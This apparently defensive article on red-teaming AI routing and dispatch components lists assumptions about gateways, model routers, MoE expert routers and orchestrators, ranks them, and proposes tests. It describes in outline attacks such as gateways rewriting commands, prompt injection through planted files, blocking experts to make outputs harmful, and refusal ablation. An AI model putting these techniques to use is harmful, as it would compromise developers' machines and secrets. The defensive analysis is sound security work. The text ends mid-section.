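# Red-teaming architectural assumptions in AI systems: trusted routing and dispatch

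## Routing components and the trust placed in them

Many AI systems contain routing components, which are any parts that decide where a request, a fragment of text or a command goes next. Some sit inside a model and choose which portion of it processes each word. Others choose which model answers, which company's server handles the request, or which program acts on the answer. Dispatch is the last of these steps, handing a task or command to the agent or tool that will carry it out.

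Designers mostly choose routing components for cost and convenience and take their behaviour for granted. They assume that an intermediary passes on what it received unchanged, that a request for one model reaches that model, and that a cheap path gives an answer as safe as an expensive one. Each is an architectural assumption, a belief about how components behave that the design relies on but that is usually unwritten and untested. Every kind of component described below has failed in tests or in real use. For instance, *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that intermediaries were caught inserting malicious code into the traffic they carried.

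### What red-teaming is

Red-teaming comes from security work. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a red team as a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack on an organization, in order to improve its defences by showing what a successful attack does and what works for the defenders. AI developers adopted the term and broadened it. The 2023 US executive order on AI, as quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), describes "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which could cover nearly any organized search for flaws. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls current usage overly broad and, for its main argument, narrows the term to jailbreaking (getting a model to produce what its developer tried to prevent).

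A safety test suite is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule that testers use to measure how often a system gives harmful output. The result is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a stated judge scores as successful. Testers can compare two models by running the same suite on both.

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) from Microsoft's red team recommend starting from the harm someone could suffer and working backwards to the paths an attacker might take. One of their lessons is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". A benchmark measures kinds of harm its builders already had in mind, while red teaming can find new ones but takes much more human effort. Its discoveries can then become the basis for new benchmarks.

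One of the Microsoft cases shows why red teams should target the whole system. An application that processed video used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video library, which let a crafted file reach internal resources. A list of prompts probably wouldn't have exposed this flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes many current efforts for looking at the model alone and neglecting the production system around it, which is where most routing components are.

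### One request through a coding assistant

Take an invented company that gives its developers a coding assistant built from ordinary parts. A developer asks it to fix a failing test.

The client, a program on the developer's laptop, acts first. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The client bundles instructions, a list of tools the model may use, a description of the working folder and the developer's message, and sends the bundle to an address in its settings. The company controls the client and its settings, so it controls what leaves the laptop and where it goes. It does not control everything the model will see, because the server arranges the pieces into the final prompt and adds its own system message.

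At this company the address belongs to an API gateway, an intermediary that forwards requests to model providers. Much of the literature calls it an API router, though relay, proxy and aggregator are also used. A gateway gives access to many providers through one address and one key, and handles billing and load balancing in one place. This convenience has made gateways popular. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 240 million downloads of LiteLLM, the dominant open-source gateway, from the Docker software library. OpenRouter, a large hosted service, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

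The laptop's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a separate one to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that between the two connections the entire exchange exists as plain text, including source code, tool output and any passwords in the traffic. The gateway can read all of it, rewrite it in either direction, delay it, make it fail or redirect it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the gateway is a legitimate endpoint of both connections. A company that rents a gateway instead of running its own gives this power to the vendor. Either way, the gateway is a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parts that different parties control or that hold different privileges.

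The next component, a model router, reads the query and chooses which whole model will answer it. Xie and colleagues distinguish it from a gateway, which picks an account with a provider, though some commercial services both choose the model and forward the query. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes the common two-model design, in which a small classifier gives each query x a complexity score S(x). If S(x) falls below a threshold τ, the query goes to the cheap, weak model; otherwise it goes to the expensive, strong one. The operator tunes τ on typical queries so that only a chosen fraction reaches the strong model.

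Routers of this type decide where every request goes but do not change the text. The classifier adds little delay. In another design, the cascade, the system tries models one at a time, starting with the cheapest, until one gives a good enough answer, so a hard question may have to wait for several models.

### How an MoE layer picks its experts

Suppose the chosen model is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, process each token (a word or piece of a word). Every MoE layer has its own expert router, a small network that scores the experts and picks which few will run. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out the standard arithmetic in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*. A toy layer with four experts, of which the router picks k = 2, illustrates it.

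A token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, I. From it the router computes one score per expert:

r = (1.2, 1.1, 2.0, −0.5)

The top-k step keeps the two highest scores, those of experts 3 and 1. Experts 2 and 4 get weight zero and never run. A softmax over the two survivors then turns their scores into weights that add up to one:

w₃ = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.2) ≈ 0.69, and w₁ ≈ 0.31

The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the two experts compute:

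O = 0.69 · E₃(I) + 0.31 · E₁(I)

Real experts return long lists of numbers. If here expert 3 returns just 10 and expert 1 returns 4, the output is about 8.1.

Expert 2 missed selection by 0.1. If its score rises from 1.1 to 1.3, it replaces expert 1. If expert 2 then returns −2 for this token, the output falls to about 6.0, even though no expert has changed. The weights vary smoothly among the experts that run, but selection is all or nothing, so a small shift in scores can bring in a different sub-network.

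Real layers allow far more combinations of experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the models Jiang and colleagues studied, picks 6 of 64 experts, which gives 74,974,368 possible combinations in a single layer, and a token passes through many layers.

An expert router reads only the model's internal numbers for one token at one layer, and it changes only the mixture of experts. Its choices can also cause delay. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) lists inputs that overload some experts as a way to deny service to other users. The developer shapes the router's choices by training the model, and whoever hosts the model can override them. A company that buys answers over an API normally sees neither the router's choices nor any overrides.

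### From the model's answer to the developer's machine

The model's answer returns through the gateway. Bolin describes it as either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured command that the model writes and other software executes. For the failing test, the first answer is probably a tool call to run the tests and report the output.

When a model issues a command, an orchestrator receives it. An orchestrator is any agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents or tools. In Codex, the orchestrator and the client are one program, which executes the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again until the model answers without a tool call. The orchestrator reads everything the model and the tools return. It can alter, drop or delay a command, and it chooses which agent or tool carries it out. It can also ask the developer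 for permission before proceeding, although Fu and colleagues write that most users run coding agents in a mode that approves actions automatically.

The company controls this program, but has less control when the orchestrator delegates to an agent at another firm. Agent2Agent, which Lotfi and colleagues call the dominant protocol for such delegation, does not let the delegating side see the remote agent's model, memory or tools.

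The tool is the last component in a request's route. A coding assistant's tools run on the developer's machine and, as Xie and colleagues stress, with the developer's authority, so a shell command can read files, change them or install packages. Codex sandboxes its own shell tool but not tools provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside tools to an agent. Bolin notes that MCP tools must enforce their own limits and that an MCP server can change its list of tools mid-conversation. Third parties often run these servers, so an outsider may control this last step.

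Then the loop repeats. Codex resends the whole conversation with each query, and Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. The gateway could therefore read the growing transcript hundreds of times and handle as many commands before a machine runs them.

### Integrity, fidelity and neutrality

The phrase "trusted routing" runs together three properties that can fail separately.

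Integrity means that the content is unchanged. Xie and colleagues define it exactly, under the name "faithful relay". Let b be the request body the client sent and b′ the body the provider received, r the provider's response and r′ the response the client accepted. Integrity fails if b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r. The client holds only b and r′, so it has nothing to compare them with, and according to Liu and colleagues no provider enforces a cryptographic check that would reveal a change. Fu and colleagues point out that permission prompts, allowlists and automatic review all treat r′ as if it were r. They also distinguish tampering with the response from prompt injection, in which an attacker influences what the model decides to write, whereas a tampered response may have been harmless when the model wrote it.

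Fidelity means that the request reaches the promised destination. Xie and colleagues treat it as a separate guarantee, "destination authority", under which the readable request never goes to an address outside an approved set. This may be weaker than a customer expects, because it covers the address but not the model behind it, and they assume that the provider is honest. *TrustedARI* (2026) proposes a gateway that releases connection secrets to the agent so that the agent can verify the provider's identity itself. The design covers intermediaries for tools as well as models, because a tool call can also be sent to the wrong destination.

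Neutrality means that the choice of route does not change how safe the result is. It is the most awkward of the three to promise, because model routers exist to exploit differences between models. A company that sends easy queries to a weaker model wants the models to differ in capability but not in safety. Lotfi and colleagues observe that the router's decision determines capability, safety and cost, and that the router bases this decision on untrusted input. Jiang and colleagues found expert selections inside an MoE model that turn safe outputs into harmful ones without any change to the experts' weights.

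A gateway can forward a request unaltered but send it to a cheaper model than the one the customer is billed for. It can also send the request to the correct model and then change a command in the reply. Even when the gateway works correctly, the model router may have chosen a model that is less likely to refuse requests.

Shafran and colleagues use "control plane integrity" to mean that hostile queries cannot subvert the routing decision. The term does not cover whether the content arrives unaltered.

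The tools for checking these properties also differ. A canary is a unique decoy, such as a fake credential or link, whose use proves that someone read it. It reveals spying, which can happen without any loss of integrity because a gateway can copy everything without altering it. Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which software is running on a remote machine, and it can support claims about integrity and fidelity. Xie and colleagues caution that it establishes which code is running, not that the code behaves well. Checking neutrality seems to require sending the same requests through different routes and comparing the results.

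### Where the attacker stands

NIST (2025) sorts attacks on generative AI partly by what the attacker controls. The attacker with the least access is a user who only sends input, which in the running example means anyone who can type to the assistant. Shafran and colleagues assume no more access than this. Their attacker controls part of a prompt and may have mundane aims, such as getting strong-model answers at the weak-model price or running up somebody else's bill.

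A third party who plants content never talks to the assistant. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer who emails hidden instructions to a person whose assistant summarizes the inbox. For a coding assistant, the instructions could be hidden in a web page or a file in a downloaded package. The attack works because, as NIST explains, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

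The operator of a component can mount an attack without tricking a model. NIST's list of attacker capabilities doesn't include this position, and the definition comes from the work on gateways. Xie and colleagues assume an adversary who can run any code in the gateway, read and write its databases, and choose which account serves each request. Someone who has broken into a component, or tampered with its software before the company installed it, is in much the same position as its operator. The host of an MoE model is also an operator, and Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker in that role who can read the routing scores and block chosen experts without changing any weights.

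An attacker who can alter model weights has deeper access to the system. NIST mentions openly published weights and public fine-tuning services as ways to get this access, and lists control of training data separately. Routers also have weights, and Lotfi and colleagues warn that a model router may contain a backdoor before deployment.

A tester's or attacker's knowledge of a component is separate from their position. White-box access lets them see the component's internal weights and state, which black-box access hides. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because Shafran and colleagues' black-box attacker prepares the attack on a different router, such as one trained at home, and then uses it on the target without any trial queries. A tester therefore has to record both the position and the knowledge behind every finding, since an attack that works for an ordinary user with no view of the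 internals is far more worrying than the same result from somebody who already runs the server.

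## Listing the assumptions, with methods from other systems

Testers should start by listing what the coding assistant's design takes for granted, because those who go straight to attacking it will mostly find flaws they already suspected. AI red teams rarely report this stage. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about red-teaming in ordinary cybersecurity. Every AI paper reports exploiting an AI component, but none reports preparing for the engagement, scanning the target or analysing it for vulnerabilities. The cybersecurity papers cover those stages better, but none reports exploiting an AI component.

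Other fields have practised the missing stage for decades, and their methods combine into a procedure of six steps:

1. Draw how data flows through the system.
2. Mark the trust boundaries.
3. Write each unstated belief as a sentence that could be false.
4. Ask who gains if it is false.
5. Choose an observation that would show it.
6. Rank the beliefs by damage and reach.

### Drawing the data flow and its boundaries

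Threat modelling means working out from a system's design how someone could attack it. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* dates Microsoft's first documented methods to 1999 and describes a version for non-experts, centred on a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) lists the elements to look for: processes, data stores, the flows between them and the external entities that interact with the system. An older Microsoft guide, *Threat Modeling*, also includes trust boundaries and requires only simple diagrams and tables.

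In the coding assistant, the client, gateway, model router, model and tools are processes. The developer and the firms behind the model and the outside tools are external entities. The data stores, which are easier to overlook, include the source code, the gateway's logs and the settings file that holds the gateway's address. Anyone who can edit that file decides where every request goes. Requests and replies need separate arrows, because integrity can fail in either direction.

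Trust boundaries separate the laptop from the gateway, the gateway from the provider, and the client from each outside tool server. A less obvious boundary lies within the prompt, where text from a downloaded package sits beside the developer's instructions. The company cannot see inside the provider's servers, so the diagram shows the expert routers as a box marked "unknown".

The mnemonic STRIDE then helps turn the diagram into a list of threats. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Shostack's version applies the list to each element, and all six threats apply to the gateway. Its operator could pass off one model's answer as another's, rewrite a command, deny having done so, copy a password or drop requests. A rewritten command would also run with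 the developer's authority, which is an elevation of privilege.

STRIDE handles integrity well but neutrality badly. Suppose the model router sends a harmful request to the cheaper model, which answers it where the expensive one would have refused. Nobody has spoofed an identity or tampered with anything, and the router has worked as designed. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE for novices but warns that it may miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch. Listing assumptions can catch some of the problems that a list of threats misses.

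### Writing beliefs that could be false

Intelligence analysts use a technique called the key assumptions check, one of twelve in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). *Key Assumptions Check*, a short summary of the technique, describes how analysts write their current conclusion where everyone can see it, list every premise that must be true for it to hold, challenge each one, and cut the list to the premises the conclusion needs. The check is particularly useful for a group that has worked on one issue long enough to form a strong mind-set, which probably describes most engineering teams.

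For the assistant, the conclusion might be that developers can safely let it run commands on their laptops. One premise is that the command that runs on the laptop is the command the model wrote. A tester can use this wording because a single altered character would make it false. Wording the premise as "the gateway is secure" would be no use, because nobody could say what would refute it.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* suggests asking what the system must never do, because the answers often reveal hidden assumptions. A company might answer that its source code must never reach outsiders. But if the company rents its gateway, its assistant routinely sends source code to the gateway's operator, which is an outsider.

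Older texts on security and networks describe assumptions that designers repeatedly fall into. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles, including complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This principle requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. It also makes reusing an earlier approval suspect, because the requester's authority may have changed since the check.

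Both points apply to the assistant. The client treats whatever arrives from the gateway as the model's own words without identifying the actual source. A developer who clicks "always allow" for an outside tool relies on a remembered approval, even though the tool's server can change what it offers mid-conversation.

A missing check can go unnoticed for a long time because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explain, normal use does not include attempts at improper access. Testers also cannot count on designers having followed the principle of complete mediation. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, lists it among the principles that "failed to thrive", while least privilege (giving each program only the powers it needs) became a staple of security practice.

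### Why safe links do not make a safe route

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues against another common belief, that checking every link is enough to check the whole route. Its example is copying a file from one computer's disk to another's. The disk may return bad data, software may make a mistake while copying between buffers, a processor may glitch, the network may damage or lose a packet, or either machine may crash. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the damaged or lost packets.

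Their alternative is to check the file at the ends. After the transfer, the program on B reads the file back from its own disk, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the transfer starts again. With this check in place, a better network reduces retries but doesn't affect whether the final copy is right.

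A failure at MIT shows what happens without such a check. Gateways linked several local networks there, and a checksum protected each hop from one gateway to the next, so programmers assumed the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data in a gateway's memory, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed. Over time, the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printed listings.

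The assistant has the same layout. It encrypts data on each hop, but the data is in plain text inside the gateway. The MIT programmers' belief therefore belongs on the list of assumptions almost word for word.

### Asking who gains, and whose authority they borrow

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* bases red-teaming on asking whether a system works for the interests of the people it affects and whether it could work against them. Asking both questions about one assumption at a time helps identify who could benefit if it is false. If the gateway sends a request to a cheaper model than the customer paid for, the gateway's operator keeps the difference. If text in a downloaded package can trigger a tool call, the package's author can run commands on someone else's laptop.

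A belief stays on the list even if the answer is "nobody". The MIT gateway ruined files without anyone intending it.

Attackers often exploit permissions that belong to a component. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file.

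Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources. The user authorized it to write the debugging output, the company authorized it to write the statistics, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using. The staff later added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two authorities. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down used fourteen logical operators.

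The coding assistant is a deputy of the same kind. It reads instructions from the developer and text from strangers, and it acts on both with the developer's permissions. For each action in the diagram, a tester can ask who requested it and whose permissions it uses. If the two differ, the design relies on an assumption that the tester can add to the list.

Hardy also observes that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, but became wrong when someone later gave the compiler an extra permission. An assumption list can go out of date in the same way, so the tester needs to revisit it whenever a component gains a permission, even if the component's code has not changed.

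### Choosing an observation

Before running anything, the tester now decides what would count as evidence against each belief. According to Knowt's *Analytic Techniques Review*, a set of study notes, analysts do something similar in the key assumptions check, where they identify developments that would force them to abandon an assumption.

The source of an observation affects what it can show. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a receipt whenever it delivered a message to a machine. Saltzer and colleagues report that applications never found these receipts very helpful, because much could still go wrong after delivery. A program needed to know whether the other side had acted, and only the application at the far end could confirm that. Similarly, when the assistant gets a success code from the gateway, the code is evidence that something answered, but only weak evidence that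 the right model did. Likewise, if a tool reports that the tests passed, the tester should check the results file on disk.

The size of a test matters as well. At one swap per million bytes, and assuming that swaps occur independently, a 10,000-byte test file would have passed through the faulty MIT gateway intact about 99 times in 100. By the same arithmetic, if a component fails on one request in 100, a run of 300 tests still has about a 5% chance of finding no failures (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers should therefore report the number of attempts along with any clean result.

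Some failures leave no trace. Saltzer and Schroeder consider relying on records of a break-in instead of preventing it, and compare this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the damage will show. They doubt that this works well for computers, because an intruder usually causes no physical damage and a clever one can erase the logs. Decoys avoid the problem of erased logs because the evidence appears on a machine that the tester controls.

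### Ranking by damage and reach

Most lists will be too long to test in full. *Assumption Surfacing*, a guide to a decision-making technique, sorts assumptions on a grid of potential impact against plausibility and treats those high on both as the most serious. A belief that everybody relies on and nobody questions has probably never been tested, so it can make sense to start there, even though a tester might prefer to start with the doubtful ones.

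A tester can keep impact but call it damage, and replace plausibility with reach, the number of people or requests that a single failure affects. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism supports this change. They advise designers to minimize the machinery that all users share, because every user must be satisfied that it is safe. A gateway that serves a whole company is shared machinery.

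The ranking leaves out likelihood. Sinha and colleagues want red teams to estimate, before the engagement, how likely an attacker is to exploit each asset. A company with good incident records should do that, but one that has just rented its first gateway would mostly be guessing.

### How a domestic block took YouTube off the internet

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube, and much of the world lost access to the site for about two hours. The cause was the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. When two announcements cover the same address, routers follow the one for the smaller block of addresses.

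YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses. Pakistan Telecom set up a false route for 256 of them, including all three that served youtube.com. Accounts differ on how it did this inside its own network. Bellovin's *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008) describes machines that took over YouTube's addresses, while Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, in *The Day the YouTube Died* (2008), think Pakistan Telecom discarded the traffic. The route was meant for Pakistan, but Pakistan Telecom also announced it to PCCW Global, the company that connected it to the wider internet, and PCCW passed it on.

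Brown and colleagues found the false route in 97 networks less than two minutes after it first appeared. YouTube took 80 minutes to respond, according to *YouTube Hijacking*, a reconstruction by RIPE NCC, Europe's internet address registry. YouTube first announced the same block of 256 addresses, but recovered only some of the traffic because the two announcements were now equally specific. Eleven minutes later, it announced two blocks of 128 addresses. Networks that received these announcements used them instead of the false route, but many networks ignore such small blocks. PCCW withdrew the false route at about 21:00 UTC, which ended the episode.

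Every router worked as designed, following the rule about specific routes and accepting its neighbour's announcements. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* calls this transitive trust and faults PCCW for not checking whether its customer had a right to those addresses. PCCW could have filtered the announcement, but Brown and colleagues observe that filtering one's own customers mostly benefits everyone else. So although PCCW was best placed to check, it had little to lose by not doing so. A tester should look for the same mismatch wherever a gateway vendor could verify something that only its customers care about.

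Asking who gains would not have predicted this failure. Brown and colleagues quote the head of Pakistan's telecommunications authority: "We are not hackers. Why would we do that?" His objection seems fair, since the aim was a local block.

RIPE NCC also warns that its data cover announcements, not traffic, so they can't be used to work out how many sites lost their connection to YouTube. A gateway's log is similarly limited, because it records which model the gateway chose, or reported choosing, and doesn't prove which model answered.

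### Two servers that disagree about where a request ends

Large websites usually put a front server between their users and the back server that does the work. The front server checks each request and forwards it, often sending many users' requests one after another over a single connection. Both servers therefore have to agree on where each request ends. In HTTP, the protocol of the web, a sender can mark the end by stating the body's total length at the start or by sending the body in pieces and marking the last one.

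*HTTP Request Smuggling* (Linhart, Klein and colleagues, 2005) describes what happens when a request contains conflicting signals about its length. For example, the front server may read the body as 100 bytes long and forward all of it, while the back server reads the body as ending at byte 60. The other 40 bytes stay in the connection, and the back server treats them as the start of the next request, which may belong to somebody else. An attacker can use this to get a request past the front server's checks, because the front server processed those bytes as part of a body, or to attach text to another user's request.

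A tester could examine either server alone and find little wrong with it. Sinha and colleagues argue more generally that individually safe components can combine into an unsafe system. The assumption list therefore needs entries about pairs of components. In the coding assistant, one such pair may be the permission checker, which reads a command to decide whether to allow it, and the shell, which reads the same command to run it. If they divide the text differently, the shell may do something the checker didn't approve.

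### Decoy passwords in the Tor network

Tor hides its users' locations by sending their traffic through a chain of volunteer relays, each of which removes one layer of encryption. The last one, called the exit relay, contacts the destination. Almost anyone can volunteer to run an exit relay, and if the user's connection to the destination is not itself encrypted, the relay's operator can read everything sent over it, including passwords.

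Tor users had to assume that exit relays forwarded their unencrypted traffic without exploiting it. Chakravarty, Portokalidis and colleagues tested this assumption in *Detecting Traffic Snooping in Tor Using Decoys* (2011). They set up their own mail servers, created accounts that no real person used, and logged in through exit relays over unencrypted connections, using a different set of credentials for each relay. Strangers later logged in with some of those credentials.

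Comparing the traffic at both ends would have missed this copying, but the decoys exposed it, and their unique credentials narrowed down where it happened. They did not fully identify the culprit, because someone watching the network between the relay and the mail server could also have copied the credentials. Decoys can refute the assumption that an intermediary is honest but cannot confirm it. An untouched decoy is even weaker evidence, because a careful thief may ignore an uninteresting mailbox or wait a year before opening it.

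### Where the analogies weaken

A gateway is ordinary software in the same position as an exit relay or the MIT machine, so the lessons from those older systems apply to it almost unchanged. They apply less well to components that learned their behaviour from data, such as expert routers, many model routers and any orchestrator that uses a language model to assign work.

Learned routers have no written specification. When YouTube became unreachable, engineers could explain every network router's choice by a published rule, and web developers can consult the HTTP standard to find where a request ends. But suppose a model router gives a query a complexity score of 0.43 and sends it to the weak model because the threshold for the strong model is 0.5. No document specifies whether 0.43 was the right score, so nobody can call the decision a violation.

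Saltzer and colleagues' remedy also depends on knowing the right answer. Their checksum works because the file on B should match the file on A. If the provider signed a model's reply, an end-to-end check could confirm that the reply arrived unaltered, but it could not confirm that the router chose correctly, because there is no original to compare the choice with.

The tester can partly make up for this by writing requirements that compare outputs. For example, rewording a request without changing its meaning should not change which model answers it, and both models should refuse the same harmful requests. Software testers call these metamorphic relations and use them when nobody can say what a single output should be. Testing them gives a failure rate, and someone has to decide what rate is acceptable, whereas a single altered command from a gateway is enough to count as a failure.

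The other difference is that a learned router's decision depends on the content it routes. An internet router uses the address on a packet, so rewording an email doesn't change its path. A model router has only the text to go on, so anyone who writes part of the prompt can influence where it is sent. The filter that PCCW lacked has no close equivalent here, because there is no register of who may use which words. End-to-end encryption, which Saltzer and colleagues favour for keeping data private, would hide the text from the router, which needs to read it.

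Test traffic has a related weakness. A decoy login looks like any other login to a Tor exit relay, but a model router may score a decoy prompt differently from a real one and send it to another model. The result then covers only the route the decoy took, so testers should record that route whenever the system reveals it.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that AI failures are hard to explain, that some emerge only in rare situations, and that many have no known fix, whereas common software flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes that a small change can repair. They still think AI red-teaming belongs within cybersecurity. They point out that closed-source programs are also opaque, and that BGP remains insecure because it is too entrenched to replace. Their opponents want separate institutions for AI flaws and fear that old procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

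For routing, Sinha and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the request passes through both kinds of component and an attacker will exploit whichever one fails. The older methods are still good for listing assumptions, even where they don't provide a way to test them.

### Eight assumptions for the coding assistant

The table applies the procedure to the invented company, which rents its gateway. Damage is 3 if an attacker can run commands or take secrets, 2 if developers get worse or less safe answers, and 1 if the company only loses money or time. Reach is 3 if one failure can affect every developer, 2 if it affects users of a particular tool or package, and 1 if it affects a single session. The score is damage times reach. If scores tie, the position easier for an outsider to reach comes first.

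| Rank | Assumption | Attacker position | Test | Damage × reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | The command that runs is the command that the model wrote. | Gateway operator, or someone who has broken in | Request fixed, harmless commands through the gateway and compare what arrives with what the tester specified | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 1= | Nobody uses the secrets that pass through the gateway. | Gateway operator, or someone who has broken in | Put a unique decoy credential in a test project and watch for its use | 3 × 3 = 9 |
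| 3 | Text in a file or web page cannot trigger a tool call that the developer did not want. | Third party who plants content | Plant a harmless instruction to create an empty marker file, then look for the file | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 4 | The permission checker and the shell read a command in the same way. | Third party who plants content | Give both a set of harmless but oddly formatted commands and compare their readings | 3 × 2 = 6 |
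| 5 | A tool that a developer approved last week still does the same thing. | Operator of the tool server | Change a tool on a test server after approval and see whether the client asks again | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 6 | The model on the bill is the model that answered. | Gateway operator | Send the same questions through the gateway and directly to the provider, then compare the answers statistically | 2 × 3 = 6 |
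| 7 | The host runs the model's expert routers as the developer trained them. | Host of the model | Compare refusal rates with those of a trusted copy, or ask the host for attestation | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 8 | Rewording a request does not move it to a model that refuses less often. | Ordinary user | Send harmful requests in several wordings, recording the route and whether the model refuses | 2 × 1 = 2 |

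The scores are rough judgements, and five of the eight assumptions tie on 6. Multiplying the scores only gives an order for testing the assumptions, so a 6 is not three times as bad as a 2. The top two assumptions involve the same attacker, so the tester could begin with the decoy credential, which is probably the easier test. The fourth assumption depends on the third, because planted text has to influence a command before a disagreement about the command's format can do harm.

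The rewording assumption ranks last because this assistant's users are the company's own developers, who have little reason to coax harmful answers from it, and a successful attempt would affect only one session. In a public chatbot, anyone could try and the harm could fall on outsiders, so the assumption would rank near the top.

The company may be unable to test the expert-router assumption. A trusted copy exists only if the developer has published the model's weights, and the host may not offer attestation. If the assumption can't be tested, the tester should keep it on the list and mark it as untested, with the reason. If the company later lets the assistant release software to customers, the whole table needs new scores, because reach would extend beyond the company's own developers.

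## Why standard safety test suites miss attacks on internal components

Before building tests for the eight assumptions, the company could ask whether somebody has already tested them. Model developers often publish scores from safety test suites, but these scores cover much less of the coding assistant than a buyer might think, because of how the suites produce them.

### From prompt to grade

AILuminate is a family of test suites from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. MLCommons lists a safety suite at version 1.0 and a draft jailbreak suite at version 0.5. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety suite, which covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. The official test has 1,000 prompts per category, which MLCommons keeps secret so that developers can't tune their models to them. Some prompts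 ask for something harmful outright, and others use a simple trick, such as claiming to come from a safety researcher.

A program sends each prompt to the system under test, collects the response and passes both to a judge, a group of language models that together label the response as violating or not. The score is the percentage of violating responses, and the grade compares it with the score of a reference system. Suppose the reference system gives 240 violating responses to the 12,000 prompts and a new model gives 100. The new model gives 0.42 times as many, so it earns "Very Good", which requires less than half. "Excellent" requires a rate of about 0.1%, or 12 violating responses.

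Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, an older suite built around 510 harmful behaviours, write the same kind of calculation as a formula:

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here y is a harmful behaviour and g is an attack method that generates N test prompts, x₁ to x_N. The model f answers each prompt with up to T tokens. The judge c returns 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these N scores.

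The formula treats the model as one fixed function, so it has no term for the route a request takes to or through the model. Each prompt is self-contained. The judge receives the response and the behaviour, but no record of what any program did.

### What the scores measure well

Standard safety test suites are good at comparing models under equal conditions. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the number of tokens the tested model generates could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had each chosen their own number. HarmBench fixes it at 512. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a jailbreak suite that runs the same systems with and without attacks and uses one judge for both, so that the difference reflects the attacks. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack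 than in the plain safety test, and six of them dropped by two grades.

Models can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to jailbreaks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a security research nonprofit, reports the results of running 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were deliberately basic, so finding none doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks, but the results are still useful to a buyer choosing between these models.

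The judge is a weak point even in a straightforward comparison. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges identical responses to one prompt-based attack on two Llama models in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. HarmBench's judge rated Llama 2 as easier to break, while OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 as easier, but only the second difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A human annotator found little difference between the two models.

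Wan and colleagues also used refusal-direction ablation, an attack that suppresses refusals by altering the model's internal activity. All eight judges scored it 58 to 91 percentage points above the prompt-based attack. A suite can therefore register tampering inside a model if someone runs it on the tampered model.

### The model runs only on its default routes

Standard safety tests run a model without changing its expert routers, so the score describes how the model behaves with the experts those routers select. If a host later blocks some experts, the published score still describes the original model.

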